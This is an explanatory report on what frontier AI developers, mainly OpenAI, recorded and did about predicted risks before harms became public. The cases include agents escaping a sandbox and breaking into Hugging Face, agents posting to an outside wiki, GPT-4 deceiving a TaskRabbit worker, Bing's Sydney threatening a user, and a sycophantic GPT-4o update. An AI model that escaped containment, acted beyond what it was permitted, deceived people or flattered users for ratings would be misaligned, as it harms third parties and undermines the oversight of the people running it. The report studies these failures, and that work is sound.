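# What frontier AI developers recorded, shared and did about predicted risks before public harms

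## What counts as an internal risk prediction, and how to tell what was done with it

An internal risk prediction is information that pointed towards a harm and that a frontier AI developer held before the harm reached the public. It can be a formal estimate, a bad test result, an alarm from monitoring software or a message from a worried employee. Frontier developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. They test their models before release and monitor them afterwards, so their staff often learn about a danger before anyone else can.

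Companies' use of such information is now a matter for the courts. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents (AI models that use tools and carry out many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one) broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the company misled the public about how unsafe its products are, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). An OpenAI spokesman replied that the lawsuit appears to single out one company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Judging a dispute like this requires knowing what kind of information the company had, who in the company had it, and when.

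### How a developer finds out first

In red-teaming, staff or hired experts deliberately try to make a system behave harmfully so that they find its weaknesses before others do. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), which the company filed under an international reporting scheme, describes the red-teaming of GPT-4o, released in 2024. More than 100 outside red-teamers, who together spoke 45 languages, tested several versions of the model over some months before the launch.

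A capability evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do. One such test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can discover and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI explains in its technical report on the Hugging Face attack that it runs ExploitGym without the filters that block dangerous cyber activity in its public products, because it wants to measure the most the model could do and design safeguards to match. The drawback is that the company runs a very capable system with some of its restraints off. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how it meets new AI laws, OpenAI still treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's abilities, since better tools and techniques may later draw more out of it.

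Developers also make risk forecasts, which state how likely a future harm is or what would change that likelihood. OpenAI writes in the same framework that it estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, from biological and other weapons, and from "loss of control", meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The framework's risk tiers describe what a model can do, without giving probabilities.

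Once a model is running, the company depends on monitoring software, user reports and its own employees. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) invites staff to report any good-faith concern that a model could harm customers, third parties or society, and its examples include gaps in red-teaming and insufficient safeguards.

This work produces two kinds of published document. A safety framework is a developer's policy naming the capability levels at which it will add safeguards or stop. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for instance, sets thresholds for the dangerous capabilities the company chooses to track. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them before OpenAI develops it further. The first version dates from December 2023 and already covered forecasting as well as testing, according to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework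 (Beta)*, an entry in an archive of AI policies. A system card, published with a model, summarises its tests, risks and safeguards. It is the natural first place to look for a prediction, but the developer decides what goes in.

### One risk in four forms

One example is the risk that an agent leaves its sandbox. A sandbox is a test environment on a sealed-off set of computers, where a model can try things without touching the company's other systems or the internet.

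A risk forecast might read, to invent an example, "There is a one in ten chance that an agent in our cyber tests reaches the internet this year, and a higher one if many agents share the same software." The nearest published equivalent, in OpenAI's framework, is much vaguer. It counts among loss-of-control risks any autonomous conduct that would be a crime, such as theft or extortion, if a person did it. That covers a break-in but gives no date, cause or likelihood. Safeguards can also reveal a forecast that nobody published. OpenAI writes in its technical report that it designed the network controls on its research environment with unauthorised outbound traffic in mind, so it must have had some idea that such traffic could occur.

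A test finding is a result showing that a system already behaves harmfully under test conditions. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* describes one from October 2025, which OpenAI made public eleven months later. OpenAI was testing whether a model could cite publicly available data. The model could not find what it needed, so it uploaded a file to a public file-hosting service and then tried to cite that file as its source. This was similar to an escape but milder, because the model acted on the open internet without being instructed to but attacked nothing.

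A warning sign is an actual event or alert, noticed inside the company, that resembles the later harm on a smaller scale. On 27 June 2026, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI that something was scanning machines inside its research network. Responders traced the scan to agents in an ExploitGym test. The agents were using an internal software store to exchange messages and to reach other machines. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

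The last form is the staff warning, a message from an employee telling managers that a harm is likely or a safeguard is inadequate. An example would be an engineer writing in June that hundreds of agents share one password and that the sandbox will not contain them. OpenAI's account of the weeks before the attack mentions no such message. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* quotes an unnamed employee who told TIME that "Models have broken out of sandboxes before". But the employee said this after the attack, and it would count as a staff warning only if someone had sent it to a manager beforehand.

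Sorting predictions by form matters because each form supports a different accusation. A forecast shows that a company had thought about a kind of harm, but not that anyone expected this model to cause it this summer. The June alert is much stronger evidence of that expectation, because it concerned the same family of tests, arrived on a known date and reached people who could have stopped the run. A staff warning would be the strongest evidence that a particular manager knew. The forms can overlap. When agents misbehave during a test, the event can be both a finding about the model and a warning about the sandbox, and a company may record it as one and miss the other. Something like this may have happened on 27 June. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026), California alleges that OpenAI interpreted the agents' search for weaknesses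 as part of the capability evaluation.

### The four questions

Four questions make the cases comparable:

1. Did someone write the prediction down at the time?
2. Who received it: the team that ran the test, the company's leaders, its board, outside evaluators, regulators or the public?
3. What did the company do about it?
4. Did the writing, the sharing and the response all come before the harm?

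Identifying an internal risk prediction is harder than it looks, because computers record nearly everything. Reuters' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity* reports that OpenAI is searching roughly 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of data for past misbehaviour by its agents. A log entry that nobody read before the harm is evidence of what the agent did, but it is not a prediction, because nobody knew about it. One can still ask whether somebody should have looked.

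Saying that "the company knew" is usually too imprecise. By OpenAI's account, agents began leaving each other notes in the software store on 12 May, and an internal team saw some of this activity around 26 May. Yet OpenAI writes that in early July the existence and significance of this message board "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". So in May, one team may have known while the people with the authority to act did not. OpenAI's statement about its leaders also protects them, and outsiders can't verify it until they can read the internal messages from those weeks.

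The third question rarely has a yes-or-no answer. The responders on 27 June looked into the alert and made a decision that turned out badly, which is different from nobody opening the alert. A few days later, the agents' activity knocked the software store out of service. OpenAI responded by taking the store offline, withdrawing the shared password and blocking the weak points it had found. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and the agents got out through another flaw the next day. Each case therefore also requires asking what the response was aimed at. Here, OpenAI repaired the store and went on with the tests.

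A company may learn of a problem before a harm and disclose it afterwards, or may find it only when it searches its archives after the harm is public. OpenAI concedes in its report that, in hindsight, some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Hindsight also makes a signal look clearer than it was at the time, when it was one of many.

### Where the records are

Outsiders know roughly what records exist at OpenAI, mostly from the company's own policies. Other developers may arrange things differently.

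Test logs hold the raw activity of models and agents. The next level of records consists of scorecards and written results, which OpenAI says model developers, product teams and risk reviewers examine. When something goes wrong, a response team assesses how severe it is, investigates, and checks whether the law requires a report to the authorities. This work produces tickets and sometimes a retrospective. The most revealing documents are perhaps those that accompany a decision to go ahead. Under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI documents why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable, including the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification may no longer hold. If such a document exists for a model that later caused harm, it would be almost enough to answer the first question.

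Staff messages are scattered across ordinary work channels because OpenAI's policy encourages employees to raise safety concerns there first. If that doesn't work, they can go to the Compliance team or use an anonymous line. Compliance tracks each concern and may pass it to senior leaders, to the Safety Advisory Group (an internal panel that makes recommendations on risk) or to a committee of the board. Under the policy, OpenAI aims to acknowledge reports of misconduct within two business days and provide an update within 30 days. The policy sets no such targets for safety concerns, and OpenAI says its review of them is not a formal investigation. A warning could therefore leave few records even if the employee followed the policy.

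City & State PA (2026) reported that in August 2026 a group of state attorneys general called on OpenAI to preserve its records of the Hugging Face attack, including material on the unreleased model and on how the company discovered the incident.

### How internal findings get out

Most of what the public knows comes from the companies themselves. Their reports have dates and technical detail that no outsider could supply, and an admission against the company's own interest, like the one about early signals, deserves a good deal of weight. But the companies also choose what to cover. For the July attack, OpenAI brought in two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, which published 91 pages of analysis. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July.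 That excludes the sightings in May and the alert of 27 June, so the independent analysis covers the attack much better than it covers the warnings.

OpenAI has since set up a regular channel for investigating and disclosing cases in which models act against their instructions or intended goals. Under its *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September 2026, any employee can flag a case. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports targets of six business days for cases that are ready to publish and twelve for those that need a minor investigation. Complex cases, which are likely to be the ones the public would most want to hear about quickly, have no fixed timetable. They include cases in which OpenAI may have to notify an outside party.

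Outsiders sometimes find the evidence first. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers found about 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki and reconstructed the deleted pages from its edit history. OpenAI then acknowledged that its agents had written to outside websites and that it had not disclosed the episode. Because anyone can check this kind of evidence, it is strong evidence of what the agents did, but it doesn't show who inside the company knew.

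Regulators can demand documents but do not always get them. California alleges that OpenAI answered a 30 September investigative order with a 14-page letter about events it had already disclosed, and did not provide the documents the state had requested. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. The state also alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents at least 80 times during testing and had made only 27 of those cases public. OpenAI gave the state that figure, but the state's lawyers presented it in a document written to win a case. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that the company reported these cases itself, that nobody has separately confirmed them as cyberattacks, and that no court has ruled on the claims. Until OpenAI's letter is public, it is safest to treat "lost control" as the state's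 description.

Discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant internal documents, could produce better evidence than any of this, because people wrote those documents before they knew the outcome. So far it has given the public little about predicted risks. Florida's complaint against OpenAI quotes internal notes, but those reproduced in PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* are about whether the company should become a for-profit business. Even genuine documents need to be read in context, because lawyers quote the sentences that help their case.

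Some evidence comes from leaks and interviews. For its account of ChatGPT users who lost touch with reality, The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Telegraph India's *What OpenAI did when some ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* explains that some spoke with the company's approval and others anonymously, because they feared for their jobs. Those who had approval have a reason to favor OpenAI. Readers cannot tell how much the anonymous ones were in a position to know, or whether they had a grievance. Agreement between several of them helps if they are independent sources. The media had already published much of the material in the "OpenAI Files", a long compilation by two watchdog groups, according to Nolan (2025) in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*. Treating the compilation and the original articles as two confirmations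 would count the same evidence twice.

Outsiders see only part of the record and cannot tell how large a part. OpenAI described its first six misalignment reports as an initial set that did not reflect the full range or severity of incidents, according to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*, and the company is still searching its data. The absence of a recorded prediction is therefore only weak evidence that none existed. Nor does the lack of an alarm provide strong evidence that nothing was wrong. When the first troubling ChatGPT conversations came to light in 2025, OpenAI's investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

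## OpenAI's forecasts before the release of GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4, a language model, on 14 March 2023, less than four months after launching ChatGPT. Before the release, OpenAI recruited expert forecasters to predict how the launch would affect the rest of the AI industry. This is the clearest known case of a developer commissioning a risk forecast. Most public information about the forecast comes from a few sentences in OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*.

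### The acceleration forecast

OpenAI worried that a powerful new model would make its rivals hurry. Developers might race each other and let safety standards fall, bad norms might spread, and more powerful AI might arrive sooner. OpenAI called these dangers "acceleration risk." For example, a competitor that had planned a year of testing might cut it to three months to catch up.

OpenAI chose forecasters with good records in forecasting competitions. It asked them how changing the release's timing, its publicity and the way the model was sold would affect concrete indicators of acceleration. The forecasters predicted that several changes would reduce acceleration, including delaying the release by a further six months and publicising GPT-4 more quietly than GPT-3 in 2020.

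The forecasters were predicting the effects of a delay, not recommending one. A forecaster could believe that a delay would slow the race and still oppose it, perhaps because a less careful company would release something similar first. The case for waiting also depends on the size of the effect. Halving the chance of a dangerous race would be a strong argument for a six-month delay, but cutting it by one percent would not. The system card gives no probabilities, and it omits the questions, the indicators, the number of forecasters, the date of the exercise and the other changes the forecasters thought would help.

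OpenAI published far more about its forecasts of what GPT-4 would be able to do. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a prediction of the model's final "loss", a measure of how badly it predicts the next word in a text. Engineers fitted the curve L(C) = aC^b + c to smaller models, each trained with no more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing. Here L is the loss, C is the computing used in training, and a, b and c are constants, with c being the error that remains however much computing is added. The engineers made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training started, and it was accurate. They also registered predictions of how often GPT-4 would solve various programming problems, and reported that it did worse than they expected on the easiest group. Outsiders can compare these forecasts with the results, which they can't do with the acceleration forecast.

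OpenAI's response is only partly clear. It says it spent months on safety work before the launch partly because it was concerned about acceleration, but it does not say that the forecasters' answers lengthened that period. It gives no reason for not waiting another six months. It does give a reason for not announcing the model more quietly. Recent launches, presumably including ChatGPT's, had taught it that a quiet announcement achieves little when people can easily try a striking new ability for themselves. OpenAI also withheld GPT-4's size and training methods, citing both competition and safety. That may have slowed imitators, though it also suited the company commercially.

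There is some evidence that the predicted race followed. *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023) quotes the AI researcher Gary Marcus, who suggested in February 2023 that Microsoft's new chatbot had forced Google to abandon its caution. An April 2026 New Yorker investigation of OpenAI by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reports that after GPT-4's release Jan Leike, a safety researcher at OpenAI, emailed members of the board that companies like Google were "learning that they should deploy faster and ignore safety problems". Tech Brew describes the investigation as drawing on hundreds of pages of previously undisclosed documents. The forecast was about the difference that waiting would make, and neither Marcus nor Leike could know what would have happened if OpenAI had waited.

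The forecasters made their prediction before the release, and OpenAI recorded it, at least in summary. But the public learned of it from a document released with the model, too late for anyone outside the company to argue for a delay. OpenAI deserves some credit for disclosing the prediction, since it was not obliged to publish a forecast that made its own timetable look hasty.

### Six months or eight

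Two versions of the system card give different lengths for the safety work. The copy on OpenAI's website has six months, while a copy that readers quoted online around the time of the launch has eight months in the same sentence. The six-month version also has an extra footnote explaining that some safety work, such as tests of unfinished versions of the model, began even earlier, and its later footnotes are each numbered one higher. This suggests that OpenAI first wrote "eight", then changed it to "six" and added the footnote, but the card includes no explanation.

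GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, a little over seven months before its release, so the dates don't show which figure is right. The two figures probably reflect different views of when the safety work started. Both periods are long by later standards. According to people who spoke to Fortune (2024), OpenAI gave its staff nine days to test GPT-4o in 2024.

Some members of the public were using GPT-4 about six months after it finished training, before its official release. The day after the launch, Microsoft confirmed that its new Bing chatbot had been running an early version of the model for the previous five weeks (Fortune, 2023). Bing users therefore had access to the model more than a month before they could read about its risks in the system card.

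### What the outside experts found

OpenAI began recruiting outside red-teamers in August 2022 and eventually engaged more than 50 experts, in fields from cybersecurity and nuclear risk to law and healthcare. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do* (2023) called the resulting system card "unusually explicit". OpenAI acknowledges that most of the experts had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and it thinks its way of finding them favoured the risks that academics and AI companies already worry about.

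The card compares two versions of the model. OpenAI had trained the first, "GPT-4-early", to follow instructions but had added few safeguards. Testers could push it to produce hate speech, encouragement to self-harm, help with planning attacks and directions to illegal content. For the second, "GPT-4-launch", OpenAI trained the model to refuse many such requests and built automatic filters to detect misuse. GPT-4-launch also scored 19 percentage points higher than OpenAI's latest GPT-3.5 model at avoiding false claims about the world, and 29 points higher at avoiding invented additions to a text that a user had supplied.

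Some risks remained. The Federation of American Scientists' *How Do OpenAI's Efforts To Make GPT-4 "Safer" Stack Up* points to an example in which the current model still agreed to write a program that calculates attractiveness from gender and race. In a more worrying test, a red-teamer connected GPT-4 to tools for searching the scientific literature, looking up molecules and checking suppliers' catalogues. Starting from a leukaemia drug, the system found similar chemicals for sale. The red-teamer ordered one, and it arrived at their home even though the supplier had required a university or laboratory address. OpenAI notes that someone could use the same method to find alternatives to dangerous compounds.

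The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies AI risk, ran the test most similar to the later agent incidents. ARC gave GPT-4 a simple program for running code and tested whether it could copy itself to new servers, earn money and avoid shutdown, which it mostly could not. In one task, though, GPT-4 asked a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment.

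ARC's reassuring result applied to a weaker model than the one OpenAI released. ARC never had access to the final version, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. OpenAI writes that shortcomings in such areas had limited the earlier versions. ARC also couldn't train the model further on particular tasks (fine-tuning). OpenAI states in the system card that ARC would need to test the final version and fine-tune it before anyone could reliably judge what GPT-4-launch might do, but it released the model without either step. The Federation of American Scientists reports that ARC itself called its testing insufficient.

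Of all the work before the release, the red-teaming does best on the four questions. OpenAI recorded the findings, changed the model because of them and published a long account on release day. But OpenAI wrote that account itself and describes the examples in it as "cherry picked" to illustrate particular concerns, so they don't show how often the model misbehaved.

### GPT-4 in Bing before the safety review

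Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and was building its models into Bing, its search engine. The two companies ran a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models. Microsoft writes that they established the board's procedures in 2021, and that a model with certain capabilities needs a review before its first release or before its use in a product. It also writes that the companies reviewed GPT-4 this way. The dispute is about whether Microsoft gave users in India access to the model before that review.

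Rosie Campbell testified in 2026 that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 through Bing in India before the safety board had evaluated it, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team until 2024, was a witness for Elon Musk in his lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. She said OpenAI needed to establish reliable habits before its models became more powerful, but she did not claim that this deployment had put users in much danger.

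A summary of the journalist Keach Hagey's book *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* also describes a test in India without the board's approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, made a vaguer claim in 2024 that some of his colleagues thought Microsoft had put a new GPT-4 version into Bing before testing it properly. Microsoft denied this at the time, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*.

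That denial does not really rebut Campbell's claim, because Microsoft could have tested the model properly by its own standards and still skipped the joint board, or it could have thought that a small trial didn't count as a release. But nearly all the people making the claim come from OpenAI, and they may have heard it from the same colleagues. The date of the joint board's review and a list of the models in the Indian trial would settle the question. On balance, the sworn testimony and the accounts from OpenAI's former directors described below make it likely that Microsoft ran the model before the review.

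### The complaint that came before "Sydney"

The new Bing opened to a limited group of users in early February 2023. Within days, the chatbot was insulting some of them and calling itself Sydney. It told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that it loved him and that he was not happily married. The harm was public and embarrassing, though modest compared with later cases.

More than two months earlier, a user in India named Deepa Gupta had reported something very similar. On 23 November 2022, Gupta wrote on Microsoft's support forum that a Microsoft chatbot named Sydney had become rude. When Gupta threatened to report it, the chatbot allegedly replied that nobody would listen and added, "You are irrelevant and doomed." Mollman could not confirm that the replies were authentic, but they resemble what Roose and others saw. The post is dated before Roose's conversation, so it is unlikely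 to be a hoax modelled on it.

Microsoft told The Verge that Sydney was an old code name for a chat feature based on earlier models, and that it began testing the feature in India in late 2020. This is compatible with Campbell's testimony if Microsoft added GPT-4 to an existing trial in 2022. But outsiders cannot tell which model Gupta was using, so the complaint is evidence of a warning about Sydney, though not necessarily about GPT-4.

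Gupta's post gave Microsoft a written warning sign before the harm, but it may not have got far inside the company. A researcher who found the exchange said that the support representative who answered had no idea what was going on. Microsoft said that it had used insights from the earlier tests in developing the new Bing, but it did not comment on Gupta's complaint. After Roose's conversation, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told him that such things would be "impossible to discover in the lab". Scott may have been right about the lab, but Gupta had already discovered them in the public trial.

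Semafor reported that Microsoft's vice chairman, Brad Smith, maintained that the company had thoroughly assessed the technology before release. Microsoft's visible response came after the bad publicity, when it limited conversations to five turns, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India*. Microsoft said it did so because very long sessions could confuse the model.

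OpenAI may also have predicted the Sydney episode. The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI staff had warned Microsoft against rushing GPT-4 into Bing, because reducing the inaccurate and strange replies could take time. If that warning exists in writing, it is a much better prediction of the episode than anything in the system card, and Microsoft could have acted on it.

### What OpenAI's board heard

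OpenAI's nonprofit board was supposed to oversee the company, but it relied on Altman to tell it what was happening. The New Yorker reports that at a meeting in December 2022 he assured directors that a safety panel had approved several features of GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director who specialised in AI policy, asked for the paperwork and learned that the panel had not approved the two most controversial features, one for fine-tuning the model and one for using it as a personal assistant. Hagey gives a similar account, in which three enhancements had supposedly been approved but only one approval was on record. The two accounts may share a source, but they could be checked against the panel's paperwork.

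As another director, Tasha McCauley, left the same meeting, an employee asked her whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had briefed the board for hours without mentioning it. If this account is accurate, at least one director heard about the skipped review some two months before Bing's public launch, though nothing in it suggests that she also heard about the chatbot's behaviour. In a deposition shown to the jury in Musk's case in 2026, McCauley testified that the board had "real doubts" about whether it could trust what Altman told it, according to the local news site Piedmont Exedra.

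A similar dispute arose in 2023 over GPT-4 Turbo, the next version of the model. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, recorded in a memo that Altman had apparently said it needed no safety approval and had cited the company's top lawyer, Jason Kwon. When a colleague checked with Kwon, Kwon replied that he was confused about where Altman had got that impression. An OpenAI representative told The New Yorker that the matter was "not a big deal". Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes the reporters' description of the memos and notes as an accumulation of "alleged deceptions and manipulations". Some of the evidence comes from people who now run competing companies, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Messages written at the time are harder to dismiss, though readers see only those the reporters selected.

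In mid-2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of its computing power to a "superalignment" team, which would work on how humans could control AI far more capable than themselves. OpenAI warned in the announcement that failing to do so could lead to human extinction. In the investigation, four people who worked on or with the team said it received between one and two percent of the company's computing power. OpenAI disputes this. It dissolved the team in 2024.

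TechCrunch reports that the skipped review in India was one of the board's reasons for dismissing Altman in November 2023. He returned within five days. A law firm then reviewed the events and briefed two new directors orally. People involved told The New Yorker that the firm never wrote a report, partly on the advice of those directors' personal lawyers.

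## ChatGPT, emotional dependence and self-harm

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and used it in ChatGPT. Some people treated the chatbot as a friend or a counsellor, and several families say in court that it encouraged a relative's delusions or suicide. OpenAI had written about users' emotional reliance on GPT-4o before those deaths.

Evidence that OpenAI knew GPT-4o answered distressed users badly is much harder to find in public documents than evidence that it knew people may grow attached to a human-like chatbot. Attachment is a general risk that academics were also discussing, while bad answers to people in distress would mean that a specific product was unsafe.

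### What testers noticed in GPT-4o

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) has a short section on emotional reliance. During red-teaming and internal trials, OpenAI saw people using language that suggested a bond with the model, such as "This is our last day together." OpenAI said these cases appeared harmless but needed study over longer periods. It also predicted, without giving probabilities, that users might come to need less human contact, which could help lonely people but damage healthy relationships. It added that a chatbot that remembers personal details could make people depend on it. The section does not mention suicide or delusions.

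OpenAI was mostly thinking about GPT-4o's new voice, which it expected to make the model seem more human. The timing reflects this, since OpenAI launched the text version in May, before its red-teamers finished testing in late June and before it published the system card on 8 August. For text and images, OpenAI reported no risks beyond those it had described for earlier models.

The observation also had no bearing on whether OpenAI could release GPT-4o, because the company's Preparedness Framework had no score for attachment. Under the framework, OpenAI scored the model on cyberattacks, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, on persuasion and on autonomy. A high score on any of these would have held up the launch. OpenAI recorded and published the concern about attachment without having to resolve it first.

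### The week of launch tests

GPT-4o was the first big test of that framework. In a Washington Post report republished by the Sun Journal, three people said that members of the safety team felt pressured to rush the tests to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. The company invited employees to a launch party before testing had begun. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said. The testers completed the evaluations in a week, although employees had complained.

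A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, also anonymous, agreed that the tests took a week and that the timing was "squeezed", but thought a week was enough. The team had rehearsed, and in April it had agreed with the company's leaders that OpenAI would launch an earlier, already tested version if the results were alarming. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners". The tight schedule is well established, since both sides accept it.

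But the testers were testing for catastrophic dangers such as help with weapons and hacking. Another week of the same tests would probably not have revealed anything about emotional dependence, and many employees who were dismayed by the rush had expected the model to pass. The episode is good evidence of how much launch dates mattered at OpenAI. Jan Leike, who resigned days after the launch, complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". However, the episode doesn't show that anyone had warned about self-harm.

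### OpenAI's studies of emotional use

To follow up on the attachment it had seen, OpenAI ran two studies with the MIT Media Lab and published them in the spring of 2025.

Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, built 25 classifiers. Each uses a language model to check a conversation for a particular sign, such as loneliness in the user's messages or a pet name in the chatbot's. The researchers designed them partly from GPT-4o red-teaming data. They then ran the classifiers on more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations, without any person reading the text, and tracked about 6,000 heavy users of the voice mode over three months. A survey in November 2024 received 4,076 replies.

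Most users rarely showed any of the signs. The signs were concentrated among roughly the top tenth of heavy users, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. Some users showed more signs over the months, but Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the chatbot or something else in the users' lives was responsible.

The second study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), was a randomised trial. Participants were to talk to GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and 981 of the 2,539 people recruited finished. Each participant used text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice, and discussed personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked, which made nine groups of about 109 people.

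On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely but socialised less with other people. Those who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier, socialised less, depended on it more and showed more signs of compulsive use. Time spent was most strongly linked to emotional dependence, with a regression coefficient (how far a score moves as use increases) of 0.10, compared with 0.03 for loneliness.

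These results don't show that long conversations cause dependence. The researchers randomly assigned the voice and topic, but participants chose how long to chat, and those who were becoming lonelier may have chatted more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could therefore explain the average changes. Use was light compared with the cases now in court. Participants used ChatGPT for around five minutes a day, and even the heaviest user averaged less than half an hour. They were about 40 years old on average, and the researchers did not measure suicidal thoughts.

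Contrary to OpenAI's expectations, people who used text did worse on loneliness, dependence and compulsive use than people who spent the same amount of time with the chatbot using either voice. The advantage of voice faded with heavy use. The system card had concentrated on voice, so OpenAI may have correctly predicted attachment but focused on the wrong way of using the chatbot.

By the spring of 2025, OpenAI had data on GPT-4o itself as well as a general concern about chatbots. The data showed that a small group of heavy users was doing worse than the rest, but not that the model was dangerous to someone in a crisis. The first paper also mentioned "social reward hacking", in which an AI uses social cues such as flattery to get higher ratings from users, and OpenAI was about to release a model that did this.

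### The update that flattered users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tended to tell people what they wanted to hear. For example, it might encourage a user's anger at a relative. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post-mortem published a week later, acknowledges that such behaviour can raise concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance.

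The problem arose in reinforcement learning, a part of training in which the model writes answers, several "reward signals" score them, and high-scoring answers become more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI initially assessed that the new signal, combined with other changes, had weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

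Before the launch, automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it. But some of the experienced staff who chat with each new model, in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks", reported that this one "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.

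A few people had negative impressions of an update, but the measurements were favourable. OpenAI released the update because the users who had tried it liked it, a decision it now calls "the wrong call".

I̶t̶

The A/B test was a particularly poor check on this model because OpenAI had just trained it partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which are also among the measures the company looks at in A/B tests. A model trained to get good ratings will tend to do well on such a test, whether or not its answers are good for people.

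OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, even though its staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o "for a while". In its post-mortem, OpenAI also admits that its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the launch process. I think this is the most important admission in the post-mortem.

One group at OpenAI had built classifiers to measure emotional attachment, but the people deciding on releases were not using them. The classifiers might not have flagged this update anyway, because OpenAI designed them to detect attachment rather than flattery.

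OpenAI responded quickly after releasing the model to the public. By Sunday 27 April it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It also promised that behaviour problems could block future launches, even when A/B test results look good.

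The testers' unease was a test finding, though a vague one, and it reached the people who made the decision before the release. OpenAI does not publish what the testers wrote or how many objected, so outsiders can't tell whether the post-mortem's phrase "slightly off" is a fair summary.

OpenAI adds that people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice "wasn't a primary focus" a year earlier. This is consistent with the system card, in which OpenAI left emotional reliance for future study. OpenAI had therefore identified the risk and given it a low priority.

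### How many people were at risk

Emotional reliance became part of OpenAI's standard safety tests for new models in October 2025, almost 15 months after the system card. The company announced the change in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), together with estimates of how many users show signs of serious distress. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* converts these into numbers of people, assuming 800 million weekly users:

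| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People each week |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Adding up the rows would count some people twice, because one user can show several signs. The estimates are also fragile, as OpenAI says, because the conversations are so rare. If a detector wrongly flagged one in every thousand users who are not suicidal, it would produce about 800,000 false alarms among 800 million users, equal to about two-thirds of the 1.2 million.

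Even a small failure rate could affect many people. If ChatGPT responded badly to one percent of the 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal planning, that would be 12,000 people a week. The figures don't show that ChatGPT made anyone ill, though. In any group of 800 million people, many will be in distress, and some may have had useful help from the chatbot.

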